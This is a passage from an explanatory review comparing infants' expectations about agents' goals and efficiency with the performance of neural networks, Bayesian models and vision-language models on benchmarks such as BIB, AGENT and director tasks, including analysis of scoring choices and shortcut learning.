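| Multi-agent | An agent chooses the same object wherever it is | A new agent chooses the other object | The original agent chooses the other object |
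| Inaccessible goal | An agent chooses the same object wherever it is | It chooses the other object because walls enclose its favourite | It chooses the other object although it could reach either |
| Efficient agent | An agent takes the shortest route round a barrier | The barrier moves or disappears and the agent takes the new shortest route | It takes a wasteful route |
| Inefficient agent | An agent makes detours, with or without a barrier in the way | An agent that was always wasteful takes a wasteful route | An agent that used to be efficient takes a wasteful route |
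| Instrumental action | An agent uses a key to remove a barrier around an object, then goes to the object | With nothing in the way, it goes straight to the object | It goes to the key anyway |

Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of outcomes for each task. A model's surprise is its prediction error, and its score is the percentage of pairs in which the error is higher for the unexpected outcome. Guessing gives 50 per cent. A score far below 50 means that the error is consistently higher for the expected outcome.

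Before the test, a model can train on 28,000 simpler episodes of four kinds. In 10,000 of them, an agent moves to a lone object. In another 10,000, an agent consistently chooses one of two objects right beside it. In 4,000, a new agent replaces the first, with only one object present. In the remaining 4,000, an agent uses a key to escape a barrier around it.

Every training episode ends with the expected outcome, so the model is never trained on surprising behaviour. It also has to combine what it has learned. In the preference task, it must predict a consistent choice between distant objects, although the agents that made choices in training barely had to move.

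Infants see only the eight familiarisation trials, but they already know things before the test. Gandhi and colleagues therefore let models also use outside knowledge, either from extra training or from their design.

### What 11-month-olds expected

Stojnić and colleagues first gave 26 infants the preference and efficient-agent tasks over video calls. The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in both tasks (p = .040 and p = .016). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants really reacted to both outcomes in the same way. In a preregistered second experiment, 58 infants took part in 288 sessions, each covering one of the six tasks.

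| Task | Sessions | p-value | Did infants reliably look longer at the unexpected outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48 | .049 | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 49 | .071 | No (they tended to look longer at the expected one) |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | .891 | No |
| Efficient agent | 47 | .008 | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | .119 | No |
| Instrumental action | 48 | .853 | No |

The preference result only just passes the usual significance threshold of .05. With six tests, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would pass by luck. But the same effect appeared in the first experiment, which makes luck less likely. The evidence that infants expect agents to act efficiently is stronger.

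The four null results are surprising because other experiments had found some of these abilities in infants of about this age. Stojnić and colleagues offer an explanation for each. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared for the first time in the expected outcome, so infants may have stared at it because it was new. Buresh and Woodward had avoided this problem by showing the new person in both outcomes. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls changed before the test, and infants may have thought the agent was now somewhere else. In the instrumental task, infants had never seen a key like this one and may not have understood what it did. Earlier studies used familiar means, such as pulling a cloth to get a toy, or let infants try the tool first.

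These explanations are plausible, but Stojnić and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results. They suggest testing the explanation about the key by making objects change colour when the agent touches them. This cue has helped younger infants understand unfamiliar actions.

In the inefficient-agent task, the benchmark compares two agents with different histories taking a wasteful route, while infants saw a single wasteful agent take either an efficient route or a wasteful one. The infants did not reliably look longer at the wasteful route, but their reaction also did not differ reliably from their reaction in the efficient-agent task (p = .484).

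Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously wasteful agent to be efficient in a new setting, as Liu and Spelke had proposed. The data don't establish this, because failing to find a difference between two reactions doesn't show that they are the same, and infants showed no reliable expectation in the direct test of the wasteful agent.

### Six models and their scores

Gandhi and colleagues tested three main baseline networks. Two use behavioural cloning: they learn to predict an agent's next move from examples of moves. One of these reads the frames of each familiarisation trial in order, and the other pools them regardless of order. The third predicts the whole next frame of the video.

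*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) tests a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other. To save computation, the model processes only the three patches of each frame that changed most, which is usually enough to follow the agent in these animations.

Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, gave their network, IRENE, more help by building graphs from the benchmark's data files, which list the position, colour, shape and type of everything in each frame. Each thing is a node in the graph, and links between nodes represent spatial relations such as "next to" or "left of". IRENE therefore doesn't have to find the agent in a picture or work out that a black rectangle is a wall.

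The hierarchical Bayesian model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reads exact positions from the files, and it has a hand-built planner.

| Model | What it received | Preference | Multi-agent | Inaccessible goal | Efficient agent | Inefficient agent | Instrumental action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, frames pooled | Pixels and the agent's moves | 26.3% | 48.7% | 76.9% | 94.0% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
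| Behavioural cloning, frames in order | Pixels and the agent's moves | 48.3% | 48.2% | 81.6% | 92.8% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| Video baseline | Pixels | 47.6% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 99.2% | 50.1% | 79.9% |
| Video transformer | Pixels | 80.8% | 49.2% | 85.5% | 97.5% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
| IRENE | Symbolic graphs and the agent's moves | 48.5% | 74.9% | 85.8% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Symbolic states and a hand-built planner | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
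| Infants: reliable expectation? | Video | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The efficient-agent column is for the version in which the wasteful route repeats the agent's old path.

All the networks learned to expect agents to take efficient routes. This counts against the claim that machines don't readily acquire infants' expectations from data, at least when every agent in the training data is efficient. Preferences were harder to learn, and only the video transformer came to expect agents to pursue the same object, though imperfectly.

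These models date from 2021 to 2024, and the networks are tiny by current standards. The video transformer has about 772,000 parameters, while recent video networks often have hundreds of millions, so we can't infer much from its failures about what a large network could learn today. Researchers are still adapting infant experiments for machines. For example, *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns them into tasks for small language models trained mainly on the kind of language children encounter.

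### How the scoring differed

The networks' scores in the table are based on the largest prediction error on any frame of the test trial. Gandhi and colleagues chose this measure because averaging the error over all frames gave lower scores. Hein and Diepold found that averaging gave higher scores on most tasks. It raised the video transformer's score to 82.1 per cent on preference and from 84.7 to 92.6 per cent on instrumental action. Choosing whichever measure works best for a model slightly overstates its performance.

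The Bayesian model's scoring differs much more, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned it with examples of implausible behaviour, which the networks never saw. Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison for this reason. On preference, it scored 99.7 per cent and the video transformer about 82. This gap therefore reflects differences in input and scoring as well as the advantage of built-in planning.

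Having to interpret pictures makes the tasks harder for a network. When Gandhi and colleagues showed the episodes in 3D from an angle, the video baseline's score on the efficient-agent task fell from 99.2 to 66.3 per cent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version of their model that converts 3D images into symbolic states did about as well as the original. So for scenes this simple, the model doesn't need someone to supply the symbols.

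A prediction error can also be high for a reason unrelated to the event under study. Xu and Cai (2026) showed this with tests of physics in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*. They took a network trained on video from head cameras worn by young children, and measured its error first across the whole scene and then only where the possible and impossible videos differed. Early in training, the two measures gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs of videos (28.7 per cent). By the end, they differed for about 11 per cent of pairs. The same check on BIB would show whether a network's error rises because the agent chose the wrong object or because of something else in the frame.

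### Right answers for the wrong reasons

On the preference task, the two baselines that read frames in order predicted in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the closer object. They had learned to predict consistent choices in training, but the training trials were very short because both objects were beside the agent. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the networks could not extract the same information from longer journeys.

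The cloning model that pools frames scored 26.3 per cent, which means that in about three-quarters of pairs it predicted the agent would return to the old place. Like Woodward's reaches, the familiarisation trials leave open whether the agent is pursuing the object or the place. The model usually favoured the place, even though its training had shown agents pursuing objects in varied places.

Hein and Diepold removed one piece of a familiarisation trial at a time to see how the video transformer did better. In 52.6 per cent of cases, the most important piece came from the last two frames, when the agent reached its object. The model did almost as well after one familiarisation trial as after eight. It seems to have learned to connect an agent with the object it ends up beside, which is a sensible way to identify a goal. But unlike the Bayesian model, it shows little sign of becoming more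 confident as evidence accumulates.

The transformer's high score on instrumental action is more misleading. Its predicted frames usually show the key vanishing at the agent's first step, even though the agent hasn't picked it up. In 47 per cent of cases, the model also predicts, at least in part, that the agent will jump straight to the key, although the key is usually far away. In training, the key was always next to the agent, so the agent's first step was always onto the key. The model learned when things disappear in the training videos but not why, so it also often predicts that the barrier will vanish towards the end of the trial without anyone using the key.

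On this task, the baselines used a different shortcut and predicted that agents go straight to the object. They scored 98.8 to 99.7 per cent when there was no barrier, but only 47.1 to 62.9 per cent when a barrier blocked the object and the agent needed the key. The averages in the table don't show this difference.

In the multi-agent task, the transformer's predicted frames showed the familiar agent in place of the new one 27.9 per cent of the time. A model that mixes up the agents can't keep their preferences separate, even if it has learned that agents have preferences.

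A model can do well on the inaccessible-goal task without tracking preferences. If it predicts that agents will go to objects and that walls will block them, the agent's destination is easy to predict when only one object is reachable. When two are reachable, the model's prediction is split between them, so its error is higher whichever one the agent chooses. The unexpected outcome is the one with two reachable objects, so this higher error counts as the correct response. Stojnić and colleagues suggest this explanation for the video baseline's performance.

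The transformer may partly do something similar. Hein and Diepold measured how spread out its predictions were using entropy, which is zero when a model is certain. Entropy averaged 1.47 when both objects were reachable, 1.10 when walls enclosed one of them, and 0.58 in training episodes with a lone object. The model was therefore more certain when one object was enclosed, but less certain than when there was only one object.

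### Changing what IRENE can represent

IRENE did much better than the other networks on the multi-agent task, and Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can link preferences to particular agents. They then retrained it with only some of its spatial relations. "Local" relations give the direction between things that touch, and "remote" relations do so for things at any distance.

| Task | All relations | Local only | Remote only |
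|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.5% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Multi-agent | 79.4% | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.8% | 41.1% | 80.6% |
| Efficient agent, old path | 98.1% | 31.7% | 98.2% |
| Inefficient agent | 85.7% | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Instrumental action, object blocked | 83.5% | 48.9% | 83.8% |

(For the full network's multi-agent score, Bortoletto and colleagues give 79.4 per cent here but 74.9 in their main comparison.)

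With only local relations, IRENE has no information about a barrier unless something is touching it, so its failure to predict routes is unsurprising. Its becoming almost perfect at the multi-agent and inefficient-agent tasks is much stranger. An observer normally has to know which routes are available to judge that an agent is wasting effort. The network may have learned a shortcut, for example that efficient agents pass right beside barriers while wasteful ones often make detours in open space. Bortoletto and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain how IRENE could tell the two kinds of agent apart without representing efficiency.

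The claim about preferences is also uncertain, since IRENE's score on the preference task never rises above chance. Preferences may be easier to learn in the multi-agent task, where the objects move between trials and their location doesn't predict the agent's choice. But the network might also distinguish the agents without having learned what either one prefers.

More training did not always improve IRENE's scores. When Bortoletto and colleagues left out the episodes with keys, its average on instrumental action rose from 71.5 to 80.4 per cent. Without those episodes the network ignored barriers, which is correct when they are absent or irrelevant. Training only on agents choosing between two objects did not improve its preference score, although this training was the most similar to the preference test.

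### High scores and resemblance to infants

The Bayesian model scores above 96 per cent on all four tasks where infants showed no reliable expectation. These scores measure agreement with the official answers. Gandhi and colleagues based those answers on earlier infant studies, some of which used older children or very different scenes. Infants who watched BIB itself reliably gave the official answer on only two of six tasks. A model with the same expectations as those infants would score about 50 per cent on several of the others.

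On the inefficient-agent task, the video transformer scored only 29.5 per cent with averaged errors, because its error was usually slightly higher for the agent that had always been wasteful. Hein and Diepold point out that its average surprise was nearly the same for both agents, which is closer to the infants' behaviour than the official answer is. The score counts only which error in each pair is larger, not by how much. A model with an error of 0.101 for one agent and 0.100 for the other in every pair would score either 0 or 100 per cent.

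Infants have no comparable percentage, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers compare average looking times across a group. But the effect sizes in the second experiment allow an estimate. If the differences in looking time follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of infants would look longer at the unexpected outcome in the preference task, and 66 per cent in the efficient-agent task. The video transformer scores above both figures. This doesn't mean it understands agents better than infants do, because an infant may look away for reasons unrelated to the animation.

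To compare the baselines with infants more directly, Stojnić and colleagues expressed both looking times and prediction errors in standard deviations, then measured the typical gap between each model and the infants across the six tasks.

| Model | Typical gap from infants |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, frames pooled | 0.492 |
| Behavioural cloning, frames in order | 0.319 |
| Video baseline | 0.297 |
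| No surprise at anything (always zero) | 0.143 |

All three networks fitted the infants worse than a model that always gives zero. This is a poor result, but the measure penalises a model for having strong expectations as well as for having the wrong ones. Looking times vary so much between infants that their average scores were typically only about 0.14 from zero. Suppose a model separated the outcomes perfectly on the two tasks where infants succeeded and had no expectation on the other four. It would match the infants' pattern exactly, but its scores on those two tasks would be close to 1, so its gap from the infants' scores would be about 0.5.

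Bortoletto and colleagues found that IRENE's results generally matched infants' on four tasks: inaccessible goals, efficient agents, inefficient agents and instrumental actions. Infants had a reliable expectation on only one of these, so the matches on the other three are not evidence of shared knowledge. A useful machine may not need to resemble infants. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) examines whether infants' way of learning can help AI models learn.

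### AGENT and generalising to new situations

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is another benchmark based on infant experiments, with 3,360 trials of 3D animation. It covers preferences, efficient action and hidden obstacles. It also tests whether models can infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it, as Liu and colleagues tested with ten-month-olds. The scenes include ramps, gaps, doors and bridges, so they require more knowledge of physics than BIB's grids.

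Shu and colleagues checked the official answers by asking 300 adults, rather than infants, to rate how surprising they found a sample of 240 test videos. The average ratings always matched the official answers, and a single person's ratings matched them 91 per cent of the time.

They compared an inverse planner that includes a physics simulator with a neural network that predicts the agent's path. In the main results, both models received the exact positions of things. This comparison is fairer than the one between the Bayesian model and the pixel-based networks on BIB, because the network's mistakes can't come from misreading the picture.

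| Training | Inverse planner | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 96% | 90% |
| All but the type of trial in the test | 94% | 65% |
| All but the whole scenario in the test | 94% | 71% |

The network did nearly as well as the planner and about as well as a single adult when the test resembled its training, but it fell far behind when it had to generalise. In one type of trial, the surprising outcome shows the agent passing straight through a wall. A network trained on the other efficiency trials rated this outcome as more surprising than the possible one only 5 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned that agents prefer straighter paths, but not that walls stop them.

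The network also used shortcuts on familiar trials. In two types of preference trial, the agent always chose the object that was easier to reach in the test, and the network scored 100 per cent. When both objects took equal effort to reach, so that the correct prediction depended on the agent's earlier preference, the network scored 57 and 67 per cent. An observer who used this shortcut with real people would mistake what is easy for them to get for what they like.

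AGENT therefore provides better evidence than BIB that built-in knowledge helps a model generalise. It doesn't show which knowledge matters most, because the planner had a built-in model of physics and assumed both that goals are objects and that agents act efficiently. Both models also date from 2021. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT, but gave up because they couldn't reproduce the original models without the code.

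### Agents that interact

In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) added eight tasks to BIB's format, most with several agents. They tested a transformer that predicts the next frame from pixels. They trained it on BIB's four kinds of episode and 12 new kinds, again showing only expected outcomes.

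| What the task tests | Score |
|---|---|
| An agent copies the movements of a companion it has approached | 38.6% |
| The same, when the movement might just be a way to reach an object | 50.2% |
| A shape that moves by itself has a goal object | 40.8% |
| A shape that a spinning device knocks into motion does not | 53.5% |
| An agent who saw an object move looks in the new place | 97.5% |
| An agent who did not see it move looks in the old place | 2.4% |
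| An agent approaches a helper over a bystander | 60.7% |
| An agent approaches a bystander over a hinderer | 58.3% |

On BIB's own preference task, the same model scored 73.7 per cent, so it had learned something about agents' goals. Its mistakes with keys were like those of Hein and Diepold's transformer. It predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock, probably because it had learned how many frames usually pass before a barrier fades. In the new hindering task, it often seemed to identify the right agent to approach but predicted the wrong path. Training episodes of that kind always began near the top of the grid, and the model kept predicting movement from there.

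The model scores well on one belief test and badly on the other because it almost always predicts that the agent will go wherever the object really is. This prediction is right if the agent saw the object move and wrong if it didn't. The two scores therefore average 50 per cent, the same as guessing, even though the model is almost completely consistent. Li and colleagues add that the model may not have learned that the grey screens in the scene block an agent's view.

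Li and colleagues based the official answer for false beliefs on studies such as Onishi and Baillargeon's. But the toddlers in ManyBabies 2 also looked mostly towards the real location in both conditions, so in that respect the transformer behaved more like them than a model with a perfect score would.

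## Concepts given to a network and concepts learned from large data

The networks trained on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark had to learn from examples that agents have goals. A programmer could instead give a network a basic concept and let it learn the rest. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, the computer scientists Shify Treger and Shimon Ullman compare the two approaches, using scenes based on Woodward's reaching study. They also test vision-language models, which are given no such concept but learn from huge collections of pictures and text.

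### What one extra label does

Each of Treger and Ullman's examples is a short sequence of pictures made from icons. An actor, such as a girl or a suitcase, starts below two objects, such as a cake and a bag. It moves to one of them, and then the objects swap places. The network has to predict whether the actor will go left or right next. People, animals and hands always go to the same object in its new place, while books, flowers and suitcases always repeat their earlier path.

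Both networks first turn each picture into a list of its contents, such as "cake, bag, girl", and then predict the next move from the lists. The only difference is that one network's list also labels the actor as animate or inanimate, as in "cake, bag, animate girl". The table gives averages over 15 runs.

| Task | Training examples | With label | Without label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pictures, familiar actors | 320 | 100% | About 80% |
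| Three pictures, familiar actors | 1,280 | 100% | 87% |
| Five pictures, familiar actors | 640 | Nearly 100% | 58% |
| The same, after more training | 640 more | 100% | 75% |
| Five pictures, new actors | 640 more | 100% | 65% |
| Objects below the actor, familiar actors | 640 more | Nearly 100% | 68% |
| Objects below the actor, new actors | 640 more | Nearly 100% | 63% |

The unlabelled network could have done well on the three-picture task by memorising which actors follow objects, because the same actors appeared in training and in the test. A network that had learned this for 60 per cent of the actors, and guessed for the rest, would score 80 per cent.

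The labelled network's success depends less on animacy than it seems to. The label has no built-in meaning for the network, and Treger and Ullman got similar results when they replaced the words with strings of 0s and 1s. The label divides the actors exactly as the two rules do, so "rule 1" and "rule 2" would have worked just as well. The network may not need to keep track of the objects either. Because they swap places before the prediction, it could score 100 per cent by choosing the opposite side from before for "animate" actors and the same side for the others. Leaving the objects where they were in half of the test sequences would show whether it does this.

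The five-picture task is a fairer comparison. The network is shown what the actor did after one swap, then tested on the same actor with new objects. A careful observer could work out the actor's rule from the sequence alone, even for an unfamiliar actor with no label. The unlabelled network mostly failed to do this, which is a real weakness. But the labelled network's perfect score doesn't show that it learned from the actor's behaviour, since every new actor came with a label that the network already knew how to use.

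### Learning the label from movement

Infants don't get labels, so Treger and Ullman also had a network learn animacy from movement. They added two pictures to the start of each sequence. If the actor changed position between them, it had moved by itself and counted as animate. One network first learned to classify actors this way from 320 examples in only 20 passes through the data, then used its classifications in the five-picture task. A second network saw all seven pictures and had to learn the prediction directly.

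The first network reached nearly 100 per cent with 640 examples of the main task. The second reached about 60 per cent with 640 examples, 74 per cent with 1,280, and 85 per cent with the largest set. The first network used 960 examples in total and still did far better than the second did with 1,280, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the gap.

This experiment partly answers the objection to the label, because the network now gets the category from something visible in the scene. It also shows that splitting a problem into two easier ones can help a lot. But during the first stage, the network is given the correct answer, "animate" or "inanimate", for every example. The other network never gets those answers, so the two differ in the information they receive as well as in the order they learn things.

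A missing control is a network that receives the same animacy labels while it learns to predict movement, rather than in a separate first stage. If it did as well, the extra information would explain the result, and learning the concept first would be unnecessary. Another useful control would be a network that first learns a label unrelated to the rule the actor follows, such as whether the actor's icon is mostly red. This would show whether learning animacy in particular helps, or whether any practice at classifying actors does.

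Self-propulsion also predicted animacy perfectly in these sequences. It doesn't in everyday life, where robot vacuum cleaners move by themselves and sleeping cats don't. Twelve-month-olds did not attribute a goal to a fuzzy oval just because it moved by itself.

### When the goal comes with the data

In their last training experiment, Treger and Ullman gave one of two networks the goal. Every actor was animate and always chose the same object, whatever the alternative. One network's list included this object, as in "girl with goal cake", while the other had to learn each actor's favourite from ten examples. The test paired the favourites with new alternatives. The first network reached 100 per cent after about 20 passes through the data, and the second reached about 82 per cent after 100 passes.

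A network that receives the goal as input, as in "girl with goal cake", only has to find the cake. This helps the network predict the girl's behaviour, but the network does not infer her goal.

The comparison on new actors is also uneven. The first network started at 100 per cent, which Treger and Ullman describe as full transfer, and the second started at chance. But nobody could predict which of two objects a stranger prefers before seeing the stranger choose. The second network learned the new actors' favourites faster than it had learned the old ones, so it had learned something general about the task.

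These experiments show that a network learns faster when it is given the right variable. A larger network trained on more varied data might find that variable without help, so the experiments don't show that a designer has to choose it.

### Eight models watch Woodward-style videos

In 2026, Treger and Ullman tested that possibility indirectly by giving eight vision-language models a version of Woodward's test. In 100 videos, a person or animal moved to one of two objects, the screen went grey, and the objects reappeared in swapped positions. In another 100, a swinging pendulum knocked an inanimate thing, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. The models received up to ten frames from each video and chose which of two pictures would come next. Two hundred adults watched one video each and answered the same question.

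Treger and Ullman counted choosing the old object as correct for animate actors and choosing the old path as correct for inanimate ones. The last column of the table, calculated from their scores, shows how much more often each model chose the old object when the actor was animate than when it was inanimate. A model whose choices didn't depend on whether the actor was animate would score about zero.

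| Observer | Animate: chose the old object | Inanimate: chose the old path | Difference due to animacy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 |

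Claude Opus 4.6 did very well with inanimate actors but worse than chance with animate ones. The simplest explanation is that it has a strong tendency to expect things to repeat their path. It chose the old path for 94 per cent of inanimate actors and 63 per cent of animate ones, so it did treat the two kinds differently, but not enough to overcome that tendency. GPT-5.2 leaned towards the old object instead, choosing it for 42 per cent of the things that a pendulum had just hit.

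All eight models distinguished animate from inanimate actors, with an average accuracy of 98 per cent. Treger and Ullman conclude that most of the models, unlike infants, don't use this distinction to predict behaviour. They say that six of the eight scored between 35 and 53 per cent on animate actors, but their results show five. The conclusion fits the four models at the bottom of the table, which are older or smaller, but not the top four, which all changed their predictions in the right direction with no built-in concept of animacy and no training on this task.

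The official answers can also be disputed. Like Woodward's reaches, the videos don't show whether the actor wants the object or the place, and a quarter of the adults chose the old path. Qwen 3.5 Plus agreed with the official answer more often than adults did, but this doesn't mean it understands people better. Treger and Ullman also compare the models with infants of six to nine months, who they say score about 75 per cent, but looking times can't be converted into a score on this test.

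By late 2026 there were newer models than these, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The test did not include them, but other researchers have tested both on related tasks.

### Guessing intentions from the setting

Earlier vision-language models seemed good at recognising intentions. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 models on the intentions of people in 100 pictures, mostly ambiguous everyday scenes. All the models beat chance, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy. Larger models tended to do better, though size explained only 28 per cent of the variation in scores.

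Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, found something similar in a much larger study, of 230 models. On questions about intentions, GPT-4o scored 85 per cent and people scored 82.

These scores don't show that a model can infer a goal from behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that an observer can often guess an intention from contextual cues, because certain settings usually go with certain actions. If a woman stands at a kitchen counter holding a knife next to a loaf of bread, "make a sandwich" is a good guess before she moves. In inverse planning, the prior comes from the setting and the likelihood from her movements. A model that relies on the prior alone will still predict "make a sandwich" when she carries the knife to the dishwasher.

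The Woodward-style videos avoid this problem fairly well, because a viewer can't tell from a cake and a bag which one a girl will approach. Using plain shapes is another way to remove the setting. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine models clips of two triangles, in the tradition of Heider and Simmel's film. In some clips the triangles drifted at random, in others one chased or followed the other, and in the rest one persuaded, mocked or deceived the other. The models described each clip in their own words, and three language models scored the descriptions.

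The models scored an average of 2.3 out of 5 for mentioning intentions in the clips with persuasion or deception, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study. Their scores for simple chases were much closer to the adults'. When Zhang and colleagues played the clips backwards to four of the models, the average score barely changed. An observer who understood that one triangle was coaxing the other should describe the reversed clip differently, so the models may have been matching patterns of movement to familiar descriptions.

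However, the test gave the models 16 still frames in a grid instead of moving triangles, and they had to read the frames in the right order. When the frames were numbered, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the persuasion clips and the least to the random ones, as adults do. None of the models did this without the numbers, so part of the failure came from how the test presented time.

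### Seeing the scene from someone else's side

The same models that recognised intentions did badly at working out what someone else could see. Gao and colleagues showed them a doll facing a group of cans and asked how the cans looked from the doll's position. None of the 37 models beat chance, and larger ones did no better than smaller ones. Li and colleagues also found low scores, such as 43 per cent for GPT-4o against 92 per cent for people, and scores fell slightly as models got larger.

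The split between the two abilities was not universal. In Li and colleagues' study, QVQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 83 per cent on perspective-taking but only 31 per cent on intentions.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 103 models could work out how a string of characters would look to someone on the opposite side. Many scored below chance because they gave the camera's view instead, which accounted for about three-quarters of the errors. The models did much better when a task required only mental rotation or only reasoning about another person, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining the two.

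A helper needs to act on what someone else can see, as well as report it. The Director Task, which psychologists developed for people, tests this. A director stands on the far side of a table of blocks and asks for the largest one, but a screen hides that block from the director. The helper should therefore move the largest block that the director can see.

Zhang and colleagues gave this task to the nine models that described the triangles. The models answered correctly 71 per cent of the time when asked which blocks the director could see. When asked to move a block, they chose the correct one only 12 per cent of the time and the hidden one 78 per cent of the time. Seven models never chose correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. Seven of the nine also took a control test without the hidden block, and all of them passed, so they could interpret "largest" and identify the blocks. Asking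 what the director could see just before asking for the move raised the average for correct moves to 59 per cent.

In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a similar task with newer models, using 160 scenes and five replies per scene. Asking first what the director could see made the models do worse. In six GPT models, it raised the share of replies that chose the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points, although the models mostly reported the director's view correctly. Without the question, five of those six chose the hidden block in at most 7 per cent of replies. This is a problem for the interpretation that the earlier results seem to support, that models know what a person sees but fail to act on it.

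When GPT-5.5 wasn't asked about the director's view, it chose the hidden block in 10 of 12 scenes in Zhang and colleagues' test, but in at most 7 per cent of replies in the later test. The tests differed in their pictures, their wording and whether the model could reason before answering, so either result alone would mislead readers about what GPT-5.5 can do.

Guo and colleagues think the extra question changes how a model interprets the request. After reporting the director's view, the model seems to treat "which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. The effect was tiny when they asked which block the director meant. It also nearly disappeared when the prompt explained that the director didn't know about the hidden block and was talking only about visible ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of those replies reported the director's view correctly but wrongly chose the hidden block.

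The explanation is plausible because people sometimes ask for things they can't see. If a man calls from the next room for the biggest suitcase, he probably means the biggest in the house. When people take the test, the procedure makes clear that only objects visible to both sides count. Models that lacked this instruction may have misread the request rather than failed to understand the director.

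GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even after the question that misled the other models. The earlier failures on this task therefore don't reflect a fixed limit of vision-language models. Answering correctly about a few blocks is still much easier than following several people around a busy kitchen.

### Goals in ordinary pictures and videos

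*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on real pictures and videos, with questions that required inferring something the camera doesn't show, such as why a person stops running after a bus. The models answered in their own words, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion. People scored 93.1 per cent overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 per cent. On questions about what people intend or believe, GPT-6 Astra scored 45 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 27 per cent.

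When GPT-6 Astra received the questions without the pictures, its overall score fell to 6.6 per cent, so language alone can't explain its success. Newer models often did better, but not always. On social questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 per cent, Opus 5 scored 22 and Opus 5.5 scored 35. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than both.

On questions about intentions and beliefs, 39 per cent of failures came from missing a decisive visual cue and 22 per cent from misidentifying a person, object or role. Only 23 per cent came from misreading the intention itself. Someone who doesn't notice a bus pulling away can't explain why a runner stopped, however well they understand intentions. Letting models crop and re-examine the pictures with software tools raised scores on social questions by 18 points for Claude Opus 5 and 22 for Claude Fable 5.1. Giving such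 models an infant's expectations would not help much if they miss the events those expectations apply to.

The answers counted as correct in these tests are usually the consensus of annotators, and nobody asked the people in the pictures what they wanted. An exception is a benchmark in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) that compares the models' answers with the true goals of 348 people, using 3,477 recordings from devices they wore. Larger models did significantly better, but when the models had to state a goal without a list of options, they gave a relevant one only 55 per cent of the time.

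Some small models also make little use of visual input. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a test of 16 models that had to coordinate with a partner, partly through body signals. Changing the visual input had almost no effect on MiniCPM-8b, which seemed to rely on language. InternVL-8b produced better signals when the researchers removed the pictures.

In other cases, a model contains the relevant information but doesn't use it in its answer. *CARD* (2026) describes training simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2-VL as it follows an agent's path. The best classifier for intent was 100 per cent accurate after a quarter of the path. This shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it to choose an answer.

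Researchers have also tested whether models can generate sensible behaviour. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns classic psychology experiments into prompts for video generators. Some prompts involve going round an obstacle to reach something, and others involve choosing a tool. The prompts leave out the outcome, so the generator has to supply it. Peng and colleagues found that the videos often looked realistic without making social sense. That finding also covers scenes of helping, queueing and comforting, so it doesn't establish how well generators handle detours. A vision-language model judged the videos, and its understanding of people may be imperfect.

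### Learning from a baby's point of view

If babies learn their expectations by watching people, a network might learn them from what babies see. Researchers can test this with two collections of video from head-mounted cameras. SAYCam contains about 472 hours from three children, and BabyView contains about 868 hours from a larger group.

So far, tests of these networks have mostly concerned physics and language. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA, a network that predicts missing parts of a video, on SAYCam, which is video filmed from babies' point of view. They used the network's prediction errors to test whether it could tell impossible physical events from possible ones. It picked out the impossible event 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, while people score about 96 per cent. A larger V-JEPA model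 trained on more than 1.7 million hours of other video scored only 52 per cent.

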